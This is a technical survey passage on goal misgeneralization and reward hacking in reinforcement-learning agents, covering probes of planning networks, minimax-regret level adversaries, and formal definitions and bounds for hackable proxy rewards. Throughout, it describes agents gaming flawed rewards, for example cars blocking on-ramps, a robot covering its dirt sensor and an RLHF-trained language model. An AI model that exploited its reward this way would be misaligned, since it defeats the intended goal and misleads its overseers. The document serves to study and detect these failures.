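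Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. This fits the idea that the mouse has at least two goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. The distance-based predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker behavioural evidence for that idea than it may seem, because always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. Finding the intended goal inside a network is not enough to rule out an unintended one. An auditor who stopped after finding the cheese channels would correctly report that the network tracks cheese, but would miss its tendency to head for the corner.

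### Plans inside agents

Some of the most detailed internal evidence comes from studies of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents use a network called DRC, which repeats its computation several times before each move. Its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions.

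Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found plans in the agent's activations. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from weighted sums of activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

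To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to suppress the short route and start the agent on the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time when the choice concerned its own path, and 80.6 per cent when it concerned a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

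A probe can still rely on the wrong activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan from individual channels without a probe. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for an earlier probe. For box movement, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the differences to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

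The researchers argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. Their evidence for planning is strong, and they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained with different seeds. But their edits mostly changed the route rather than the destination, so they provide less evidence about whether the network has a separate goal that someone could read or replace. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, or explain why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes altered the plan.

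Researchers now use similar methods on language-model agents. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode the grid and multi-step plans from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, and found that its moves broadly fitted the decoded map. This could help separate a false belief from a wrong goal. For example, if the model moves to an empty square and the decoded map places the goal there, the error may be in the model's map rather than its goal. However, decoding a map does not show that the model uses it.

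### Predicting a failure before it appears

The clearest prediction based on a network's internal workings is about a small flaw in how the Sokoban agent chooses routes. Its training reward penalizes every step, so it should prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan activations don't record a route's length. The network extends several routes at once and tends to choose the one that connects first, which is usually the shortest. They predicted that the agent would choose a longer route if that route had a head start.

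To test this, researchers set the network's memory so that a 13-step route and a 7-step route were each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter. "Take the route that connects first" is therefore a proxy for "take the shortest route". The researchers predicted this proxy from the network's mechanism, but confirming it required an artificial starting state, and the agent still solved the puzzle.

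Earlier work had shown that the network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, could not solve a zigzag level larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the plan's activations faded as a route grew longer. A 20 per cent increase in the weights that maintain the plan allowed the network to solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. This points to a capability failure, because the change lets the network make longer plans without teaching it a new goal.

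The CoinRun and maze studies also began with agents that had already misgeneralized. In Breakout, the attribution profiles identified the agents that would fail when the bricks changed colour, but Beylier and colleagues present this as a link between attention and behaviour, not as a forecast. The agents may also have failed because they lost skill rather than because they pursued a proxy. None of these studies found a harmful proxy goal inside an apparently well-behaved agent and then confirmed it in an ordinary test level. Brown and Young did predict how agents would choose between unfamiliar objects, but they did so from the agents' training histories, without looking inside their networks.

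## Adversaries that search for revealing levels

An *adversary* here is an algorithm that picks levels where an agent does badly. It needs a large space of possible levels and a reward function for the intended goal. Nobody has to suspect a particular proxy first, as they would to score one, or know which activations to examine, as they would to look inside a network. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner earns less than it could when the cheese is elsewhere, so an adversary that searches for lost reward can find those levels even if nobody suspected that the mouse was heading for the corner.

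### Regret as a search signal

The adversary measures lost reward as regret, the gap between the best average return possible in a level and the agent's own:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

As before, V^R(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ under reward function R. For a mix of levels Λ, the regret G^R(π; Λ) is the average of the policy's regret in each level, weighted by how often that level occurs.

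Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 9,900 of 10,000 training levels and somewhere else in the other 100, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there gets an average reward of 0.99, so ignoring the cheese lowers its average reward by only 0.01. Ordinary training does little to correct such a small loss. But if an adversary chooses only from the other 100 levels, the mouse gets no reward and its regret is 1. A mouse that trains on the adversary's levels has to find the cheese to get any reward.

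An agent that minimizes its regret against the worst mix of levels follows the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) applied it to reinforcement learning in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In the general approach, which they named *unsupervised environment design*, designers specify what can vary in an environment, such as wall positions, and an algorithm chooses the settings to suit the agent's current abilities.

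A simpler adversary would look for the levels with the lowest return. Dennis and colleagues point out that such an adversary has an incentive to build unsolvable mazes. If walls seal off the cheese, every mouse earns zero, the lowest possible return. The regret is also zero, because no other policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by building such a maze.

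*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the two in practice. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed their adversaries to minimize return, for most training mixes about 80 per cent of the levels the adversaries kept were unsolvable mazes. The resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. The researchers also prove that the worst-case rule permits goal misgeneralization. If the best possible return on some levels is very low, a policy can satisfy the rule by doing no better than that on other levels.

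### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training and another about minimax regret. In both, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, meaning that some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than C of the true return. This share rises to β after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because training rarely finds the best policy, both theorems concern policies within a tolerance ε of the best.

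The first theorem covers training that maximizes average return on a fixed mix of levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that satisfies all three of these conditions:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\;\geq\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})$$

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C$$

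When distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can pass training but, after deployment, pursue the proxy perfectly and do badly on the intended goal.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In training, this policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α, within the tolerance. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.9 and every deployment level is distinguishing, the policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best in training but more than 0.9 below the best after deployment.

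The theorem shows that such a policy exists. Whether training will find it depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm. Similarly, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that when training leaves two substantially different goals tied, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't require a tie. Training can include evidence against the proxy and still permit the failure, if that evidence has too little effect on the average.

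The second theorem covers training that approximately minimizes the worst-case regret. If

$$\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\;\leq\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

then

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\;\geq\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon$$

Every such policy is therefore within ε of the best true return after deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in training.

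The policy can see the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the guarantee holds for every proxy, including those nobody has thought of. The guarantee also rules out large losses from lack of skill.

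Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels must approximately minimize worst-case regret. If the adversary finds only a nearly worst mix, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall.

### What the guarantee assumes

Designers don't have to name the proxy, but they must let the relevant feature vary so that the adversary can reach the revealing levels.

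The reward must also be correct in the rare levels, which is hard to ensure because designers are least likely to have checked the reward function there. If they had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the corner-seeking mouse would have no regret under that reward, and the adversary would not select the levels where the mouse ignores the cheese. An adversary that uses the training reward can therefore expose goal misgeneralization but not reward hacking.

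Finally, the agent must be able to see which level it is in. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, and the mouse can't see which and has time to open only one. The best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of about 0.5. If the mouse also ran to the corner half the time in other mazes, where it could see the cheese, its regret there would be no higher. Correcting that behaviour would therefore not lower its maximum regret, which is all the minimax rule measures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst mix of levels and in the deployment mix.

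Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that this can also stall training. Once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, such as the two doors. The paper proposes a stricter rule that continues to improve the agent on other levels, and an algorithm, ReMiDi, that follows it.

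### From random levels to edited ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training levels. In all three, the agent trained with PPO on 256 levels at a time, for 128 steps in each level.

*Domain randomization* repeatedly draws a new batch of levels from the fixed training mix, runs the agent in them and updates the policy. No adversary chooses the levels, so if 1 per cent of those in the mix are distinguishing, about 1 per cent of the agent's experience comes from distinguishing levels.

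*Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, 4,096 of them in these experiments. It alternates at random between two kinds of step:

1. In a search step, it draws new levels from the training mix, runs the agent in them without updating the policy, and estimates the regret. Levels with high enough estimates enter the store and push out those with the lowest.
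2. In a replay step, it picks levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying a level as

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C$$

where P_S favours levels with high estimated regret and P_C favours those whose estimates are old. Age matters because the estimate describes an earlier version of the agent, which may since have learned to solve the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1.

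*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent gets a better guarantee on its worst-case regret if it doesn't train on the new levels. The result applies at equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the agent trains on replayed levels with probability p and on random ones otherwise, its worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at one half, the excess can be as large as 1, so the result guarantees nothing. If the agent trains only on replayed levels, the excess disappears. Real training may never reach an equilibrium.

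*ACCEL* adds a third step, editing. After each replay step, it makes small random changes to the levels it has just used, estimates the regret of the edited copies, and keeps those with high estimates. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. They assume that similar levels have similar regret, so editing one revealing maze should produce more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied 12 edits at a time, each adding or removing a wall or moving an object. In their main experiments, no edit could turn a level with the cheese in the corner into one with the cheese elsewhere, so editing could produce distinguishing levels only from other distinguishing levels.

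Both adversaries need the best possible return to calculate regret. One estimator subtracts the agent's latest average return in a level from the best return it has ever earned there. This works in any environment, but it can miss the failure it is meant to find. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, its best and latest average returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret may be close to 1.

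The other estimator calculates the best return exactly. In the mazes with cheese, it finds the shortest path. If that path has d steps, the best return is the discount factor, 0.999, raised to the power d − 1. This requires a program that can already solve the task, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for better estimators that don't yet exist.

Dennis and colleagues had instead estimated regret by training a second agent on the same levels and taking the difference between the two agents' returns. This estimate could fail if both agents learned the same proxy, because neither would then outperform the other on the levels that expose it.

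### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. They used the corner maze, the maze with cheese and a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. In that version, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

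| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Results with adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every combination of adversary and estimator succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at smaller shares than domain randomization |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with the exact solver, but did worse than domain randomization with the best return so far |

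ACCEL with the exact solver was the most reliable combination. It avoided goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing training levels, even one in 100,000. Replay without editing, using the best return so far, was generally the least robust of the adversarial methods.

These thresholds depend on details of each environment. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2 per cent in CoinRun. In the maze with a dish, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. With the dish marked only once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Marking it more times made domain randomization much worse but hardly affected the adversarial methods. The adversaries selected distinguishing levels about as often as before, because the loss of reward is still detectable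 when the dish is more conspicuous.

Training for longer also gives an agent more experience of rare levels. By the first theorem, it should help to the extent that it brings the agent closer to the best average return, which reduces ε. In the maze with a dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the failure at a share of 0.1 per cent when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left it less robust than most of the adversarial methods were after 200 million. The adversarial methods do take longer per training run, because they need extra runs to score levels. In the cheese mazes, training took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

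In one set of tests, the revealing levels in training placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the test levels put it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region. The adversaries found and repeated the revealing levels, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to find cheese throughout the maze.

### Why the adversaries sometimes fail

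An adversary that only replays levels must first find them. The settings of these experiments imply that robust replay drew about 3.1 million new levels over a 200-million-step run. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, that gives only about 31 to learn from. If there are none in the mix, replay can never produce one. ACCEL drew about half as many new levels, but it could turn a single distinguishing level into many similar mazes.

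This limit depends on how levels are edited. In one variant, the last edit moved each object to a random position, regardless of the training mix. This filled the store with revealing levels even when the training mix had none, and it worked with either estimator. In another variant, the last edit put the cheese back in the corner as often as the training mix did, so most copies of a revealing level were no longer revealing. This variant did worse than the version in the main experiments. The first variant's success is encouraging, but the researchers knew the cheese's position mattered and made sure an edit could change it.

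The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimates, and it disappeared with the exact solver. In a distinguishing level, chests are scarce, so an agent that collects keys is unlikely to open them quickly by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9, the agent's usual return is 2.5, and its best return so far is 2.55. The true regret is 0.4, but the estimate is 0.05. An ordinary level in which returns vary a lot from run to run could easily get a higher estimate and replace the distinguishing level in the store. ACCEL then makes the error worse by filling the store with edited copies of the wrong levels, which may be why it did worse than replay alone.

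In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in other environments. They tested two common regret estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, ranging from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. The estimate based on the best return so far rose slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to select levels the agent had already mastered. Both estimates rely on the agent's prediction of its own return, which they suspect was poor because the agent could see only part of its surroundings. Training worked well when they gave the adversary only solvable levels and scored each by the agent's failure rate on it, which is close to true regret for such levels. The same score did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because an agent fails those every time.

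### From high regret to a diagnosis

High regret shows that the agent could have done better, but not why it didn't. The invented corner-seeking mouse from the earlier table and the mouse that lost its skills both reached the cheese in 12 of 100 distinguishing levels, so both have a regret of about 0.88. An adversary would pick the same kinds of level for both mice. It may also pick a long, winding maze with the cheese in its usual corner, where the mouse fails only because it gets lost.

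An evaluator therefore has to look at what the agent does in the levels the adversary finds. If most of them have the cheese away from the corner, that suggests the agent may be pursuing the corner instead. The evaluator can then score the agent on reaching the corner, and a high return would support this explanation, as it did for Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They also kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed, tried the cheese in 122 squares, and mapped where some agents failed. The maps showed blind spots, squares where even some of the better agents did badly. A blind spot in a narrow passage might be due to poor navigation, whereas failure everywhere except near the corner suggests that the agent is pursuing the proxy.

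Evaluators should also rerun the levels before interpreting them, since an agent can do badly in a level through bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time in every level, and an evaluator runs it 10 times in each of 10,000 levels. It will succeed six times or fewer in about 128 of them, so the worst 1 per cent will look like a serious weakness even though the agent is no worse there than anywhere else. To avoid this error, Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent 10 times in each, pick out the worst few per cent, and report its success rate in fresh runs on those levels.

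That test samples levels at random, so it could easily miss a very rare failure. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. A search guided by regret is better at finding such levels, but the evaluator still needs a separate random sample to estimate how often they occur.

An adversary that trains alongside the agent can also make the agent's progress hard to see. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the levels shape what the agent learns, and the agent's behaviour determines which levels come next. The return on those levels may fall even as the agent improves, because the levels have become harder. Fixed test levels, such as the 256 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for each evaluation, avoid this problem.

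### Newer ways of scoring and building levels

Several recent methods try to replace the unreliable regret estimates. Rutherford and colleagues score a level by its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. In four environments, training on the highest-scoring levels produced more robust agents than existing adversaries did. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats learnability as a practical alternative for driving, where regret estimates are noisy because rewards come mostly from rare events such as collisions and arrivals.

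Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that learnability did poorly in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. Only a small fraction of random mazes require the key, so the problem resembles that of finding rare distinguishing levels. Their own score, *maximised negative advantage*, measures how far the agent's subsequent return falls below the highest return its critic predicted during a run. Prioritized replay did extremely badly in these mazes with older regret estimates, but with the new score it was the best of the methods that rely on random levels.

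A network trained to build levels did better still. It builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it can learn which walls or doors caused the trouble. Its advantage grew when the training mazes went from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, sizes at which random generation rarely produces revealing mazes. Training takes about four times as long.

A drop in the critic's prediction when a reward fails to arrive could be a useful signal of a proxy. In the CoinRun experiments, the critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, even without a coin there. If a mouse's critic similarly predicted a reward in the corner, and its prediction fell when no reward came, the level would get a high score. But Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting training on impossible ones. A mouse that always goes to the corner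 never solves the levels that would reveal its proxy, so those levels score zero.

Learnability has the same blind spot because p is zero in those levels, and so does the estimate based on the best return so far. The more consistently an agent pursues the wrong goal, the more likely all three are to miss it. The mouse may still find the cheese by accident, especially early in training when it moves almost at random. This may explain why the best return so far worked as well as it did in the corner maze. No one has yet tested these newer scores in a setting designed to produce goal misgeneralization, so it is too early to say whether they would prevent it.

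One way around the blind spot is to train a new agent on each level to find out what return is possible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, FARR, that does this with PPO. A new agent has not learned the old proxy, but training one for every candidate level would take a lot of compute if the adversary had to search through millions. An evaluator could instead train new agents only on a few suspicious levels that the original agent never solves, to separate the impossible levels from the solvable ones.

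*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) lets the adversary vary the task together with the level, which could help reveal when an agent misinterprets its task only in certain surroundings.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulator with a *world model*, a network trained on recorded episodes from seven Procgen games to predict what the agent will see next. It then uses prioritized replay to choose which imagined episodes the agent practises on. The resulting agents did better in unfamiliar levels than agents trained with existing offline methods. However, the rewards in imagined episodes come from another network trained on the same recordings. If every recording had the coin at the end of the level, that network could itself learn to reward reaching the end, and the adversary would then measure no regret for an agent that ignores the coin.

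## Detecting exploitation of a flawed reward

When the training reward is itself the proxy, measuring regret under that reward cannot reveal the failure. The designers at least know the proxy, but they lack a good measure of the intended goal, since they would probably have trained on one if a practical one had been available.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Let R be the intended reward function, R̃ the training reward, and V^R(π) the average return of policy π under R in some fixed environment. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

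$$V^{\tilde R}(\pi)<V^{\tilde R}(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{R}(\pi)>V^{R}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans.

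| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not others. With the proxy in the first row, cleaning just the attic every day earns 1 a day. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns 0.9 a day on average, so it has a lower proxy return even though its true return is higher, at 1.9.

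Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. Over all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Randomized policies can shift those frequencies slightly in many directions. Outside these two cases, some small shift will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't solve the problem, because the same small shifts are still possible among them.

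Hackability is a poor diagnostic because nearly every flawed reward is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

The definition is more useful for examining a single training run. An evaluator can save the policy at intervals and check whether the proxy return rose while the true return fell between any two saved versions. But the definition sets no minimum size for the fall, so a drop in true return from 90 to 89.9 counts as much as a collapse.

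### The reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set a threshold by comparing the trained agent with a *reference policy*, which they call a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues make a similar comparison, but their baseline is having no agent at all.

The reference policy also helps define what counts as a proxy. Training an agent on −R would lower its true return, but nobody would choose −R as a stand-in for R. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the two rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

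$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-V^{\tilde R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-V^{R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\right]=r>0$$

Here σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and returns are scaled so that each is an average reward per step. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy does worse on the intended goal than the reference policy:

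$$V^{R}(\pi)<V^{R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a cleaning robot can sweep, idle or cover its dirt sensor. Sweeping earns 1 under both rewards and idling earns 0. Covering the sensor cleans nothing, but the training reward gives it 2. The reference policy sweeps 60 per cent of the time, idles 39 per cent and covers the sensor 1 per cent. The correlation is high:

$$r=\frac{0.60-0.62\times 0.60}{\sqrt{0.2556}\times\sqrt{0.24}}\approx 0.92$$

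| Invented policy | Proxy return | True return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.62 | 0.60 | |
| Always sweeps | 1.00 | 1.00 | Improvement |
| Sweeps 30%, idles 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Weakness |
| Always covers the sensor | 2.00 | 0.00 | Reward hacking |
| Sweeps 70%, covers the sensor 30% | 1.30 | 0.70 | Improvement, with some exploitation |

The robot that mostly idles and the robot that covers its sensor both have a lower true return than the reference, but only the second has a higher proxy return. The formal definition doesn't require a higher proxy return, because it assumes that the policy has been optimized for the proxy. An evaluator who looked only at the true return could mistake the poor performance of an idle robot produced by failed training for hacking. The evaluator should therefore compare both returns with those of the reference.

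The last robot covers its sensor 30 per cent of the time, but it is not hacking under this definition because it still cleans more than the reference. If the reference swept 80 per cent of the time, the same robot would count as hacking. A weak reference can hide exploitation, so evaluators should say which reference they used and how well it performs.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for example, the designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes earned extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives median true returns over five random seeds.

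| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model with human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The flawed rewards were correlated with the true ones under every reference policy, and training on them always produced a worse result than the reference policy. These were known or expected cases of hacking, so the results show that the definition fits familiar examples but don't measure how often hacking occurs.

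The true return can be unreliable too. For the language model, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model than the one used in training. The researchers did not train on it because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization. Nor does training on the true reward always show the best possible return. In the gridworld, one agent trained on the flawed reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference, reached a true return of 9.17, which was higher than that of the agent trained on the true reward.

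### Bounds on an unmeasured true return

Sometimes evaluators can rate the reference policy's behaviour but not the new agent's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true return for this situation. Let z be the rise in proxy return over the reference, divided by σ̃. Then

$$\frac{V^{R}(\pi)-V^{R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(z-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

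The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions is from the reference's. An evaluator calculates it by dividing how often the new policy takes each action in each state by how often the reference does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. The divergence is 1/0.6 − 1, or about 0.67, for the robot that always sweeps, and 1/0.01 − 1, or 99, for the robot that always covers its sensor.

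With these values, the bound guarantees that always sweeping improves the true return by at least 0.23, and the actual improvement is 0.40. For covering the sensor, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.62, and the actual loss is 0.60. A positive bound rules out reward hacking, but a negative one is inconclusive.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case directly. They consider every reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy, and find the one under which the policy would do worst. This gives

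$$\frac{V^{R}(\pi)-V^{R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\geq\;r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}$$

In the robot example, the guaranteed improvement from always sweeping rises to 0.28, and the largest possible loss from covering the sensor becomes 0.60, which equals the real loss. Both research groups use their formulas mainly to train safer agents. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments. Evaluators can use the formula as a cautious score to compare agents whose true returns nobody can measure.

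Its weak point is the correlation, which the evaluator has to estimate by rating a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The reference robot covers its sensor in only 1 per cent of steps, so a sample of 100 independent steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples. The two rewards would then look perfectly correlated. If the new robot covers its sensor, the evaluator would at least see behaviour that was absent from the sample. But the bounds do not apply to behaviour that the reference never shows, and Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for such behaviour.

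Estimating the divergence is also difficult outside small examples. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and calculate the divergence from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of such estimates was crucial to robustness. They also offer a version of their method for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. The worst-case weights show which mistakes in the reward would be most harmful.

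### Curves of proxy and true return

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, testing how it changes as agents become more capable. They wrote flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, and for an Atari game. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy return and a lower true return than weaker ones. By Skalse and colleagues' count, optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

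In some cases, Pan and colleagues found capability thresholds at which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and its true return fell sharply. Plots from earlier work on Atari games show a similar pattern over training time, in which the proxy and true returns rise together at first, then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. A designer who stopped testing before the collapse would have good evidence that the reward worked.

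Better optimization can also reveal a flaw that earlier agents never encountered. Skalse and colleagues cite a study that tuned training more thoroughly than earlier work on HalfCheetah, a well-known simulated running task. The agent learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

An evaluator reading such curves also needs to plot the reference policy's two returns. If both of the agent's returns fall, training has probably damaged its skills. If the proxy return rises while the true return falls, the agent is gaining reward in ways that undermine the intended goal, even if its true return is still above the reference. Checking for this pattern gives an earlier warning than waiting for the true return to fall below the reference. The distance between the curves means little by itself, because the two rewards may use different units.

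Pan and colleagues also proposed an anomaly-detection task for cases where the true return can't be measured. The task is to detect whether an unknown policy is behaving aberrantly, given a trusted policy for comparison. Their baseline detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to each action. This method doesn't require a measure of the intended goal, but an incompetent policy will also differ from a trusted one, even if it isn't exploiting the reward.

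Comparing actions can miss serious exploitation too, because small differences add up over time. Suppose a trusted policy has a 1 per cent chance per step of entering a harmful state that it can't leave, and the unknown policy has a 2 per cent chance. The two look almost identical at any one step, but after 100 steps the trusted policy has entered the state in 63 per cent of episodes and the unknown one in 87 per cent.

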